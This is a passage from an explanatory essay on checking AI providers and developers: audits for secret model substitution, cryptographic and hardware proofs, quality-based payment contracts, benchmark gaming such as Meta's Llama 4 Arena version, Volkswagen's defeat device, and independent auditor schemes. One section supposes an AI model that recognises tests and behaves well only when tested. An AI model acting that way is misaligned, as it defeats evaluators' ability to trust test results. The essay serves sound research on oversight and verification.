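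Zhu and colleagues designed a test that sends each prompt only once and uses ordinary questions, which makes it harder for a provider to notice. For each of 100 prompts, the auditor generates 100 answers with a genuine copy of the model, then ranks the provider's answer among them by how predictable each one is according to that copy. If the provider is honest, its answers are equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. The test detected several kinds of tampering better than Gao and colleagues' method, but it rarely detected 8-bit quantization. It also can't check a closed model, because the auditor needs the weights.

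Some providers return the probability the model gave each token. These probabilities shift when the weights change even slightly, and Cai and colleagues consider them the strongest evidence available from software alone. But the probabilities also vary slightly with the chips and programs used, and the auditor again needs a genuine copy of the model for comparison. The provider also decides whether to return them. In March 2025, OpenAI returned probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens at each step, while Anthropic returned none.

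A provider can pass any of these checks while deceiving its other customers if it can recognise the check.

Trusted hardware gives a stronger guarantee. Some recent Nvidia chips can run a model in a sealed area and issue a signed statement of which program and weights are inside. Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown on one such chip. It produced 3% fewer tokens per second with 64 requests running at once, as on a busy service, and 15% fewer with a single request. Guo and colleagues cite a figure of about 20% from other work. Many providers use chips without this feature, such as Google's own, and would have to rebuild their systems, which is a larger obstacle than the slowdown. The provider must also agree to take part, and customers have to trust the chip maker instead of the provider.

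Cryptographic proofs don't require customers to trust a chip maker. The provider publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from the weights that does not reveal them. It can then prove that those weights produced a given answer. But proving every answer is impractical. Producing a proof takes far more computing than producing the answer, and the existing systems that Guo and colleagues describe require whole-number arithmetic, which is inefficient on modern AI chips.

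### Auditing a few thousand requests

Guo and colleagues avoid most of this overhead by proving only a small random sample of answers. The provider first commits to its full-precision model. As it serves customers, it records a small amount of data about each token choice, which slows the service by no more than about 1%. An auditor sends requests that look like a customer's, waits for each answer and only then asks for proof. The provider must recompute the answer with the committed model and prove how much the new figures differ from those it recorded.

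An honest provider's answers differ slightly from the recomputed ones because computers round numbers, but cheating produces larger differences. In an honest run of a large Llama 3 model, 0.017% of token choices showed a large gap, compared with 1.7% for an 8-bit copy and 11% for a much smaller model.

A single audited answer may still reveal nothing. Suppose a provider cheats on 10% of requests, and the auditor recognises a cheated answer only 1% of the time. Each audited request then exposes the provider with probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The chance that N audited requests expose it at least once is

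1 − 0.999^N

For N = 3,000 this is about 95%. The total number of requests does not appear in the formula, so 3,000 audits work as well for a service with a billion requests a day as for one with a million. The table shows how the number changes with the two assumptions.

| Share of requests with cheating | Chance of recognising a cheated answer | Audits needed for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
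| 50% | 1% | about 600 |
| 10% | 1% | about 3,000 |
| 1% | 1% | about 30,000 |
| 10% | 40% | about 75 |

The 1% figure is conservative. In the experiments, the method recognised between 1.3% and 10.3% of answers from 8-bit copies, and at least 42% of answers from a smaller model.

The calculation depends mainly on the provider being unable to tell the auditor's requests from anyone else's. A provider that could tell them apart would answer the auditor honestly, and no number of audits would expose it. The auditor's requests must also resemble those on which the provider cheats. Guo and colleagues tested their method on mathematics and factual questions, which would reveal little about a provider that saved money only on long conversations.

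They also assume that a provider has to cheat on at least 10% of requests for cheating to be worthwhile. A provider that cheats on 1% is harder to detect, but it saves a tenth as much and still has a 26% chance of being caught in 3,000 audits.

The 95% figure also assumes that the auditor never accuses an honest provider. Guo and colleagues saw no false alarms in thousands of honest answers and estimate the rate at less than one in 100,000. Even at that rate, 3,000 audits a day would produce a false alarm about once a month. They therefore suggest accusing a provider only after four suspicious answers in a day. This makes a false accusation extremely unlikely, but it lowers the daily chance of detecting the 10% cheat to about 35%, so a 95% chance of detection takes a week of audits.

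Each proof takes 400 to 900 times as long to produce as the original answer, so 3,000 audits take as long as 1.2 to 2.7 million ordinary answers. That is a negligible load for a very large service but an unmanageable one for a small host. The prototype also produces its proofs inside a sealed area of an ordinary processor, so it still depends on trusted hardware, though not on special AI chips. A commitment shows only that the provider keeps using the same model. If the model is closed, customers still have no proof that it is as good as advertised.

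Guo and colleagues argue that the same proofs would expose invented tokens, because each invented token would appear as a step the model never took, but they did not test this. Velasco and colleagues offer a simpler check on how providers divide text into tokens. For each answer, the auditor estimates how many tokens the model would normally use for that text and compares the estimate with the number billed.

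The auditor keeps a running score that starts at 1, rises when the bill is higher than expected and falls when it is lower. For an honest provider, the score does not tend to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however long the audit lasts. In experiments, this method detected dishonest providers within about 70 answers. But the auditor needs the model's token probabilities, so auditing a closed model requires the developer to grant access, either voluntarily or because a law requires it.

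### Paying for results

A customer can also pay according to how good an answer is, regardless of which model wrote it. Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024), in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, work out how large such payments must be. The method suits tasks with a clear check, such as writing code that either passes a set of tests or fails.

Suppose a good model costs the provider 3 per task and passes 90% of tasks, while a cheap one costs 1 and passes 60%. At any flat price, the provider earns 2 more per task with the cheap model. Now suppose the customer pays t for each pass and nothing for a failure. On average, the provider earns 0.9t − 3 per task with the good model and 0.6t − 1 with the cheap one. The good model is at least as profitable when 0.3t ≥ 2, so t must be at least 6.67. At that payment, the customer pays an average of 6 per task for the good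 model, and 3 of that is the provider's profit.

The provider now gains nothing by overstating the token count, because the payment does not depend on it. It might still quantize the good model, but this is profitable only if the quantized copy passes almost as often as the original, and then the customer loses little.

The customer pays the provider a profit of 3 because it can't see which model is running, and this can prevent a useful trade. The customer could openly order the cheap model for 1 per task. The good model's price is 5 higher and it produces 30 extra passes per 100 tasks, so it is worth buying only if the customer values a pass at 16.67 or more. If the customer could see the model and pay only its running cost, the difference would be 2, and the good model would be worth buying from 6.67 per pass. A customer who values a pass at 10 therefore buys the cheap model, even though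 the good model's extra passes would be worth more than the extra cost of running it.

Saig and colleagues show that finding the best payment rule is the same problem as designing the best hypothesis test, a statistical procedure for deciding between two explanations of some data. Payment acts as a verdict that the provider used the good model. The true positive rate (TP) is how often the good model earns the payment, and the false positive rate (FP) is how often the cheap one does. If b is the most the provider can save by using a cheaper model, the lowest average payment that removes the temptation is

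b / (1 − FP/TP)

In the example this is 2 / (1 − 0.6/0.9) = 6, as before. The payment rises steeply as the models become harder to tell apart. If the cheap model passed 80% of tasks, the customer would have to pay 20 per pass, and the provider's profit would be 15.

Saig and colleagues found the same effect with three models of different sizes on two sets of programming problems. The easier set required higher payments because the models' pass rates were closer together. Customers who knew only an upper limit on what the provider could save had to pay about 15% more on the programming problems. The analysis assumes that customers know each model's pass rate, which they might learn from past data. The benchmark problems are also much less varied than real requests.

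Larger samples reduce the provider's profit because they make the models easier to tell apart. In the next table, the customer pays only if every task in a batch passes.

| Tasks in the batch | Payment if all pass | Chance that the good model earns it | Provider's average profit per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.67 | 90% | 3.00 |
| 2 | 8.89 | 81% | 0.60 |
| 3 | 12.35 | 73% | 0 |
| 10 | 86.04 | 35% | 0 |

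With batches of three or more tasks, the customer has to pay no more than the good model's average cost. But an honest provider then runs a large risk of going unpaid, which happens about two times in three with batches of ten. A lower pass mark reduces this risk. If the customer pays when at least 16 of 20 tasks pass, an honest provider goes unpaid only 4% of the time. However, a payment that merely covers the provider's costs is then too low to keep it honest, because it could profit by giving one of the 20 tasks to the cheap model.

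### Costly checks and customers who leave

Judging quality can be expensive, especially when a person has to do it. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) describes contracts in which the customer starts with a cheap check and pays for a better one only when the first result makes it worthwhile. The data covered 805 questions answered by three OpenAI models. The cheap check was whether the answer was longer than 250 characters, and the expensive one was having a person compare it with another model's answer.

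The best contract sent only the short answers to a human judge. The customer paid $0.47 for a short answer that won the comparison and $0.03 for any long answer. The customer gained $1.00 per question, 14% more than under the best contract that did not adapt. This figure assumes that each winning answer is worth $2 to the customer, and length is informative only for models whose answers differ in length.

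In theory, a customer that inspects at random could cut its inspection costs almost to zero by inspecting ever more rarely and promising an ever larger reward for a good result. This replaces Becker's enormous but rare fine with an enormous but rare reward, and is just as impractical. No customer could afford the largest rewards, and a risk-averse provider would refuse the contract. One remedy is to let an inspection reduce the payment but never increase it. Random inspection can then still save money, but only a limited amount.

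Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar (2026) show in *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* that both of the simple payment rules described so far can also fail because customers can usually leave whenever they like. Suppose a customer pays 6.67 per pass but leaves after the first one, perhaps because it had only one problem to solve. The provider receives one payment whichever model it uses. On average, the good model needs 1.11 attempts, costing 3.33, while the cheap one needs 1.67 attempts, costing 1.67, so the provider earns more with the cheap model. The other rule, under which the customer pays only if every task passes, doesn't work if the customer leaves at the first failure, because the provider then never gets paid and loses less by using the cheap model.

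The solution is to judge the whole record when the customer leaves. The customer then pays a fixed sum if the record is at least as likely to have come from the good model as from the cheap one. In the example, each pass multiplies the odds in favor of the good model by 1.5 and each failure divides them by 4, so it takes four passes to make up for one failure. If the customer leaves at the first failure, the provider receives the payment 66% of the time with the good model and 13% of the time with the cheap one. With a final payment of 53, the provider's average profit is 4.8 with the good model and 4.4 with the cheap one, so it earns more by serving the good model.

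The same payment favours the good model if the customer leaves at the first pass, but the customer would then usually pay 53 for one solved task. Protection against every way of leaving can therefore be expensive. The rule also sometimes denies payment to an honest provider, and making it more lenient requires the customer to promise a larger sum. If the customer does not know the models' pass rates, it can instead keep a running score against a promised level of service, much as Velasco and colleagues' auditor does with token counts. Either way, the customer needs enough bargaining power to set the terms, which a large hospital group may have and a small business probably does not.

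### Why this works poorly for rare harms

Payment by results works when the customer can measure the result and a cheaper model fails noticeably more often. Safety measures against rare harms seldom meet these conditions. Suppose that dropping a filter raises the number of dangerous answers from one per million to three per million, and that the customer withholds payment for any batch of 1,000 answers that contains one. A provider that kept the filter would lose 0.1% of its payments, and one that dropped it would lose 0.3%. Dropping the filter would be unprofitable only if the payment for each batch were more than about 500 times the saving on that batch. In the coding example, the payment was only 3.3 times the saving.

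Larger batches reduce the payment needed, but they also make an honest provider less likely to earn it. With batches of a million answers, even a provider that kept the filter would go unpaid 63% of the time. A disaster that may happen only once provides no useful sample.

The customer may also be the wrong judge. Someone who wants help with a weapon would count a dangerous answer as a pass and pay for it. A customer who noticed harm to someone else could only refuse to pay, so the provider would lose only the price of the answers, however much damage they caused.

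## What happens when developers know what will be checked?

A payment or fine can depend only on what someone measures, and a developer that knows the measure can concentrate on it. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) introduces the problem with a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

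In the model, a worker divides time among several tasks, and the employer can reward only those it can measure. When the reward for a measured task rises, the worker spends more time on it and, because time is limited, less on the tasks nobody measures.

Suppose a developer's safety team can work on improving the model's score on a published benchmark or search for dangers that no test covers. Without a reward, the team spends four weeks on each, because the developer's staff and customers care about both. Each increase in the reward for the benchmark score adds two weeks of benchmark work and takes away one week of searching. A gap in either can cause harm, so protection in this example equals the weeks spent on one multiplied by the weeks spent on the other.

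| Reward for the benchmark score | Weeks on the benchmark | Weeks on untested dangers | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Weak | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| Medium | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| Strong | 10 | 1 | 10 |

Under the strong reward, the team works three weeks longer than it would with no reward, but the public is less safe. A weak reward is better, and measuring the neglected task would be better still. If the regulator could reward both tasks at half the strong rate, the team would spend the same 11 weeks, 5.5 on each, and protection would rise to about 30.

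Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that it is best to offer no performance bonus if a worker can move time freely between tasks and the job is worthless when the unmeasured part is neglected. They suggest that this is why home renovation contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common. A builder in a hurry would skimp on care and attention to detail, which a homeowner can't easily measure. Commercial buyers can specify and monitor quality, and their contracts often do reward punctuality. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge another plausible explanation, which is that homeowners change the design so often that any deadline would be meaningless.

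The argument for weak rewards depends on the four weeks of unmeasured work that the team would do without a reward. If a developer would do no such work, a strong reward can't divert effort from it, and weakening the reward would only reduce the developer's work on the benchmark. Weak rewards therefore suit developers that have some other reason to be careful, but a regulator may not know which developers those are.

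### When the test is recognisable

Volkswagen designed some of its diesel cars to perform differently on the measured task and the unmeasured one. US regulators certified diesel cars by measuring their emissions in a laboratory. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company installed software that detected an emissions test and turned the full emissions controls on only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The affected models went back to 2009.

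Neither the agency's spot checks nor the routine tests of cars already in use had revealed a problem. A West Virginia University team and a non-governmental group, the International Council on Clean Transportation, found it by measuring emissions on the road. *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, a release from California's air regulator, CARB, describes how their results led regulators to the software. The federal agency issued its notice of violation in September 2015.

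Volkswagen puts the total cost at more than €30 billion, the German broadcaster DW reports. The risk of such a loss did not prevent the fraud, presumably because the people responsible thought they were unlikely to be caught. The company also bore most of the cost. Its former chief executive agreed to pay €11.2 million, under a settlement that may be void because of how shareholders approved it, according to Bloomberg Law's *VW Loses Top Court Case Over Diesel Deal With Ex-CEO* (2025).

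Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) give similar examples from other manufacturers in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*: smartphones that speed up during common benchmarks, and HP printers that accepted other companies' ink during testing but began rejecting it months later. They also calculate how much evidence a recognisable test provides. Suppose an AI model is equally likely to be safe or to misbehave at random on 1% of tasks. If it passes 1,000 tests, the odds that it is the misbehaving kind fall below 1 in 20,000. But if a misbehaving model can recognise a test and always behaves well in one, the odds are still even after 1,000 passes. The same calculation applies if the developer, rather than the model, arranges the good behaviour.

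### A leaderboard as a target

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where visitors enter a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Each model's score depends on how often it wins and against which opponents. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it reported a score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" (Willison, *llama 4*), which was not the version people could download. The public version ranked 32nd when it was later tested on the leaderboard (Tech Edition, *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*).

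LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, said Meta should have made it clearer that the company had customised the model to please voters. It also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, which showed long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, as The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports. However, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the leaderboard did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled this one experimental. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said in an interview that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

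Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) described a subtler advantage. Companies could test several versions of a model privately and did not have to publish the scores of those they dropped. The study, which covered two million votes on 243 models, found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions in the month before the Llama 4 release, and Google ten over three months. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

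They entered the same model twice under different names to see how much luck could affect the score. It scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. LMArena replied that the two scores were within the normal margin of error, about 20 points either way. That is true, but a company that publishes only its best score benefits from this kind of error.

The size of the benefit is disputed. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives two figures from its simulation: a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions and, elsewhere, about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation's result depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much versions vary. It estimates the gain from luck at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says this shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. LMArena also promised to mark a score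 as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in if the model's developer had tested more than ten versions at once.

Collecting new votes removes the part of a model's score that came from luck, but not the part that came from tuning the model to the leaderboard. LMArena argues that any larger gain must come from a substantially better model, and that helping companies find their best version is a good thing. Singh, Nan and colleagues tested this by training a model on varying amounts of leaderboard data. Raising the share of leaderboard data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of similar questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena points out that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI model as the judge instead of people. Even so, the result fits the Llama 4 episode, in which voters rewarded a style that Meta did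 not think worth including in its released product.

### Which rules can statistical tests enforce?

Providers can game some rules even if the tests are fair and they submit their real product. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) work out which requirements a regulator can enforce when it sees only a sample of a model's outputs. In their scheme, a provider pays a fee to enter the market and receives a licence whose value depends on its test results. The scheme succeeds if every compliant provider expects to profit by entering and no non-compliant provider does.

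Suppose the fee is $1 million and the licence is worth $10 million to a provider that passes and nothing to one that fails. Non-compliant providers are deterred from applying only if their chance of a lucky pass is at most 10%, which is the fee divided by the licence's value. If the licence were worth $1 billion, the chance could be no more than 0.1%. For the fee to deter them, providers must also pay it for every attempt. If attempts were free, a non-compliant provider with a 5% chance of passing each time would have a 75% chance of passing at least once in 27 attempts.

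But for some rules, no fee or test will work. Suppose a medical model must give correct answers more than 70% of the time for both younger and older patients. This rule sets a minimum for worst-subgroup accuracy, which is the model's accuracy for the group where it is least accurate.

| | Younger patients | Older patients | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 60% | 60% | 75% |
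| Model B | 60% | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Coin flip between A and B | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Both models break the rule, but a provider that flips a coin for each patient to decide which model answers will satisfy it without improving either one.

The regulator cannot close this loophole without also shutting out an honest provider whose single model scores 75% with each group. The expected income from the coin flip is the average of what the provider would earn with A and with B, so a licence that loses money for both models also loses money for the coin flip. The honest provider would lose money too, because its test results look the same as those from the coin flip.

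Singh, Rodemann and colleagues prove that a rule avoids this problem exactly when the patterns of test results that break it form a credal set, which is a set that is both convex and closed. In a convex set, any random mixture of two members is also a member, so a provider can't combine two failing models into a passing one. A closed set includes its own boundary, so a model that scores exactly 70% in the example must count as failing.

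A minimum average score meets both conditions, because a mixture can never have a higher average than the better of its two models. A list of separate requirements usually doesn't meet both, even if the regulator could enforce each one alone. The coin flip works just as well if we replace "younger patients" and "older patients" with "honesty test" and "security test".

An enforceable rule can still be worse than one that is harder to enforce. If the medical model needed only an average above 70%, models A and B would both pass without any cheating by their developers, even though one patient group would get wrong answers 40% of the time. Weighting that group more heavily in the average would help only if the regulator knew in advance which group it would be.

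Whether the coin flip is cheating is also debatable. It gives every patient a 75% chance of a correct answer, which is what the rule was meant to ensure. The objection to the coin flip is stronger if the rule exists to make providers build a sound model, or if doctors need the same case to get the same answer each time.

A cautious regulator can treat every mixture of failing models as a failure, but this can deter some honest firms. In one simulation, the rule limited the gap between two groups' rates of favourable decisions to 0.6. The test was stricter than the rule, so a provider with a gap of 0.5 would have lost money by entering, even though it complied. Providers took part only when their gap was about 0.45 or lower.

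### Making tests harder to prepare for

A regulator that can verify only a few safety checks can still get developers to do all of them by choosing which to verify at random. Suppose a developer should check for ten dangers at $1 million each, and the regulator can verify two of the checks. If it announces which two in advance, the developer can skip the other eight and save $8 million. If it instead draws two at random after the work is due, it does no extra work, but each skipped check has a 20% chance of discovery, so a fine above $5 million for each one found makes skipping unprofitable.

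Surprise tests make planning harder for honest firms, which may fail because they misunderstood what the regulator wanted. The regulator can avoid much of this by publishing the full list of dangers and the standard for each, and keeping secret only the exact questions and which dangers are drawn for testing. Allowing a model that fails to take a second test with new questions also protects honest firms from bad luck. If the results of the two tests are independent, a compliant model with a 5% chance of wrongly failing each test has only a 0.25% chance of failing both. However, the second test also raises a non-compliant model's chance of passing, for example from 10% to 19%.

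Testing the deployed version means buying the product as an ordinary customer would, or measuring a car's emissions on the road. It would have exposed both Volkswagen's software and the difference between Meta's two versions of Maverick. But the results arrive after customers have begun using the product. The developer may also, rightly, block a tester's account if the tester sends dangerous requests from an ordinary one. For dangers that must be caught before release, a regulator could test early and then check that the released model is the one it tested.

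Regulators can also change the measures from year to year. Suppose one of the safety team's two tasks were drawn at random after the work was done, and only that task were rewarded, at the strong rate. On average, this would have the same effect as rewarding both tasks at half that rate. It works only if someone can measure the second task. New tests are expensive, especially in cybersecurity. They also make results hard to compare, because a developer whose score falls can't tell whether its model got worse or the test got harder. Keeping some of the old questions makes comparison easier but leaves part of the test predictable.

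Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend restricting a worker's other activities when results are hard to measure. For AI developers, this could mean banning special versions for testers and giving inspectors the right to read the code and test records. Singh, Nan and colleagues propose similar rules for the leaderboard. Companies would have to leave every score public, including those of private versions, and could test only about three versions at a time. This would end selective reporting but would also expose honest experiments that went badly, so some companies might run fewer experiments.

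Inspecting the process can reveal a trick that no test of results would catch, such as a printer update timed to take effect months later. But it requires skilled inspectors who have access to trade secrets and are independent enough to report what they find. Detailed rules about which methods to use can also stop a firm from adopting better ones. And if inspectors mainly count completed forms, developers will move staff from looking for dangers to filling in forms.

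## Who should choose and pay the auditors?

Auditors have a conflict of interest whenever the company they check hires and pays them. They may lose the client if they report a serious violation, and they may gain other clients if they are known for leniency.

Suppose an audit firm earns $2 million a year in profit from each developer it audits and discounts future profit at 10% a year, so each client is worth $20 million. The firm loses a client if it reports that client's serious violation, but it loses its licence and all its clients if it hides the violation and someone finds out. A firm with five clients risks $100 million to save $20 million, so hiding the violation is profitable if the chance of discovery is below 20%. For a firm with two clients, the threshold is 50%. A firm with only one client loses the same $20 million whether it reports the violation or is caught hiding it, so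 it has no financial reason to report. There are few frontier developers, so some AI auditors may well depend on one or two of them.

If a government assigned and paid the auditor instead, the auditor would lose nothing by reporting the violation. Even a small chance of being caught hiding it would then make honesty the better choice, unless the developer offered a bribe.

Auditors also have reputations to protect. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, points out in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* that one case of fraud can destroy an auditor, as when Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron. But Arthur Andersen approved them even though it had so much to lose.

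### An experiment with factory audits

The best evidence on changing this arrangement comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 a court there began requiring heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors, because the state's own inspections seemed to be failing. The auditors measured each plant's air and water pollution three times a year and reported to the state regulator. The formal safeguards were strict. An audit firm could not work for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose its certificate over an inaccurate report.

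In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues compared auditors' readings with independent measurements at the same plants. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, an air pollutant, but the independent measurements put the figure at 59%. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors had probably not taken all the measurements.

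Working with the regulator, the researchers then randomly placed 233 of 473 plants under a new system for two years. It differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool instead of a fee from the plant.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. Duflo and colleagues call these visits backchecks.
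- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, about 29% of readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit. The new system reduced such false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where 39% of the auditors' particulate readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the backcheck readings.

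Average pollution at the plants also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), mostly because their waste water was cleaner. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which may be due to chance.

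The improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which were the most likely to face severe penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where readings were less than 1.5 times the limit. This fits Becker's condition that a higher chance of detection does little unless detection leads to a substantial loss.

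The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If only pay rose, auditors could keep the extra money and still invent readings. With backchecks alone, auditors that needed to be rehired would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of measuring.

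Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system costs $1,300 per plant and brings $7,300 in benefits. They warn that the results could weaken over time, for example if the people doing the backchecks began colluding with auditors. According to their later summary, the Gujarat government adopted the reforms in January 2015.

The conflict of interest is the same in AI, but the measurements are harder. Two competent teams should get similar readings from the same chimney, but they may disagree about whether a model could help someone build a weapon. A backcheck could still repeat a sample of an auditor's tests on the same version of the model and establish whether the auditor had run them at all. Auditors also need time to learn how a developer works. In industries where this learning is expensive, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year at a time,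 although a longer assignment gives auditor and client more time to become close.

### Paying private regulators to catch firms or to deter them

An auditor that no longer depends on its client still needs a reason to work hard. Bova and colleagues compare two ways for a government to give it one. In their model, the government licenses private regulators, and every AI firm must use one. Each regulator first decides whether to invest in good tools and staff. A good regulator costs 1 unit more to run than a poor one and catches an unsafe firm 60% of the time, while a poor one never does. Firms can see which kind they face before they decide whether to skip safety, but the government can't tell which regulators are good, so it can't just pay those ones more.

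A "bounty" pays a regulator only when it catches an unsafe firm. A "vigilant" payment goes to every regulator, but the government takes it back if the regulator misses a violation. The table shows what a regulator earns when either payment is worth 1.2.

| | Bounty: good regulator | Bounty: poor regulator | Vigilant: good regulator | Vigilant: poor regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms are always safe | −1 | 0 | +0.2 | +1.2 |
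| Firms are always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Firms are safe only under a good regulator | −1 | 0 | +0.2 | 0 |

The bottom row shows why bounties fail. Firms behave safely when they face a good regulator, so the regulator catches nobody and earns no bounties to cover its extra cost. Raising the bounty doesn't change this. The regulator in the inspection game had the same problem.

With a vigilant payment, the good regulator keeps its 1.2 because it had no unsafe firms to miss, and the poor one has to return it. The payment only has to exceed the good regulator's extra cost of 1. If poor regulators caught half of all unsafe firms, they would sometimes keep the payment, so it would have to exceed 1.33.

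Vigilant payments also have a weakness, which the top row shows. If firms are safe whatever the regulator does, a poor regulator earns more than a good one, so regulators stop investing. Some firms then learn that they can skip safety. In the simulations, regulators switched between good and poor, and some firms stayed unsafe.

Good regulators also have to catch enough unsafe firms to deter the rest. In the earlier two-firm race with a 60% risk of disaster, a firm earned 50 if both were safe and 60 if it alone skipped safety, while a safe firm with an unsafe rival earned nothing. If a regulator catches unsafe firms 60% of the time and holds them to half the speed of a safe firm, skipping safety against a safe rival earns about 44 and staying safe against an unsafe rival earns 40, so safety becomes the better choice whatever the rival does.

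In that example, a detection rate of about 40% would be just enough. At the lower edge of the dilemma zone, where the risk of disaster is 33%, it takes roughly 60%, which is also the rate Bova and colleagues consider best. They object to higher rates because these would stop firms from taking risks that pay off for the firms as a group. But here, like Han and colleagues, they count only the firms' own payoffs. When they add large harms to outsiders, overregulation is no longer an important concern. They acknowledge that nobody knows in advance what detection rate real private regulators would achieve.

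The vigilant scheme also relies on the government to discover what the private regulator missed, which in the model it always does. If the government discovered only half of the failures, a regulator that did poor work would keep its payment half the time, and the payment would have to be at least 2 instead of 1 to make good work worthwhile. If it discovered one in ten, the payment would have to be at least 10. This is Becker's condition applied to the auditor instead of the developer.

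A government might learn of failures through an accident or an informant, but it could also use backchecks, as in Gujarat, without waiting for something to go wrong. The accuracy bonus there resembled a vigilant payment because every auditor was paid, but the least accurate received less.

Even a well-funded scheme might attract few regulators if one missed violation could ruin their business. In the 2024 version of the paper, Bova and colleagues also find that the benefits are weaker with about ten AI firms than with 50, which is a drawback because there are so few frontier developers. Bounties also give regulators a reason to exaggerate violations. A system that rates auditors by how many violations they find would work like a bounty even if no government paid one.

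### What auditors would need to see

In January 2026 Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy, and colleagues proposed a detailed plan for auditing frontier developers. Brundage led the work through AVERI, a non-profit institute. Fortune (2026) reports that AVERI's funders include Fathom, which campaigns for private verification of AI, and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer. Current and former employees of frontier developers have also donated.

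Under the plan, auditors would check whether a company's claims are true and compare its practices with the law and industry best practice. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots.

The auditors would need access to the model's internals, the training process, records of the company's compute use, management minutes and decisions, and staff. To protect its secrets, the company could show the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. AI tools might also summarise documents that are too sensitive to share.

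How much an audit can establish depends on this access. The table sets out Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the audit can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely what the company provides | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Whether the company is safe as a whole |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less of the company's word | A broader view of risks across the company | That the company has not seriously deceived the auditor |
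| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions, with wider checks of systems and processes | More confident conclusions about the whole company | That the company has not seriously deceived the auditor |
| AAL-4 | The fewest assumptions | That there was no deception serious enough to change the conclusions | That the conclusions still hold after the system changes |

They recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

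The difference between AAL-1 and AAL-2 matters in cases like Anthropic's missing bioweapon filters. An AAL-1 audit of the model sold to customers would probably have missed the gap, because the fault was on the platforms where contractors rated models. An AAL-2 audit would have been more likely to find it, but only if the auditor thought to check those platforms. A developer that wanted to hide such a gap from an AAL-2 auditor might still succeed.

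To keep auditors independent, the plan would make them disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and the AI industry. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues also want governments to create an "auditor of auditors" with the power to withdraw accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of listed American companies. They do not settle who should pay, but they call for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the developer. The incentives they propose for companies to seek audits include pressure from customers, insurers and investors.

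### Audit duties in law

By late 2026, four American states had passed laws on outside auditors and Congress was considering a bill. The table shows who would control the auditor under each.

| Measure | Status | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | Who licenses or approves it | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with a mandatory annual audit | Presumably the developer | Presumably the developer | No licensing scheme reported | Presumably the developer |
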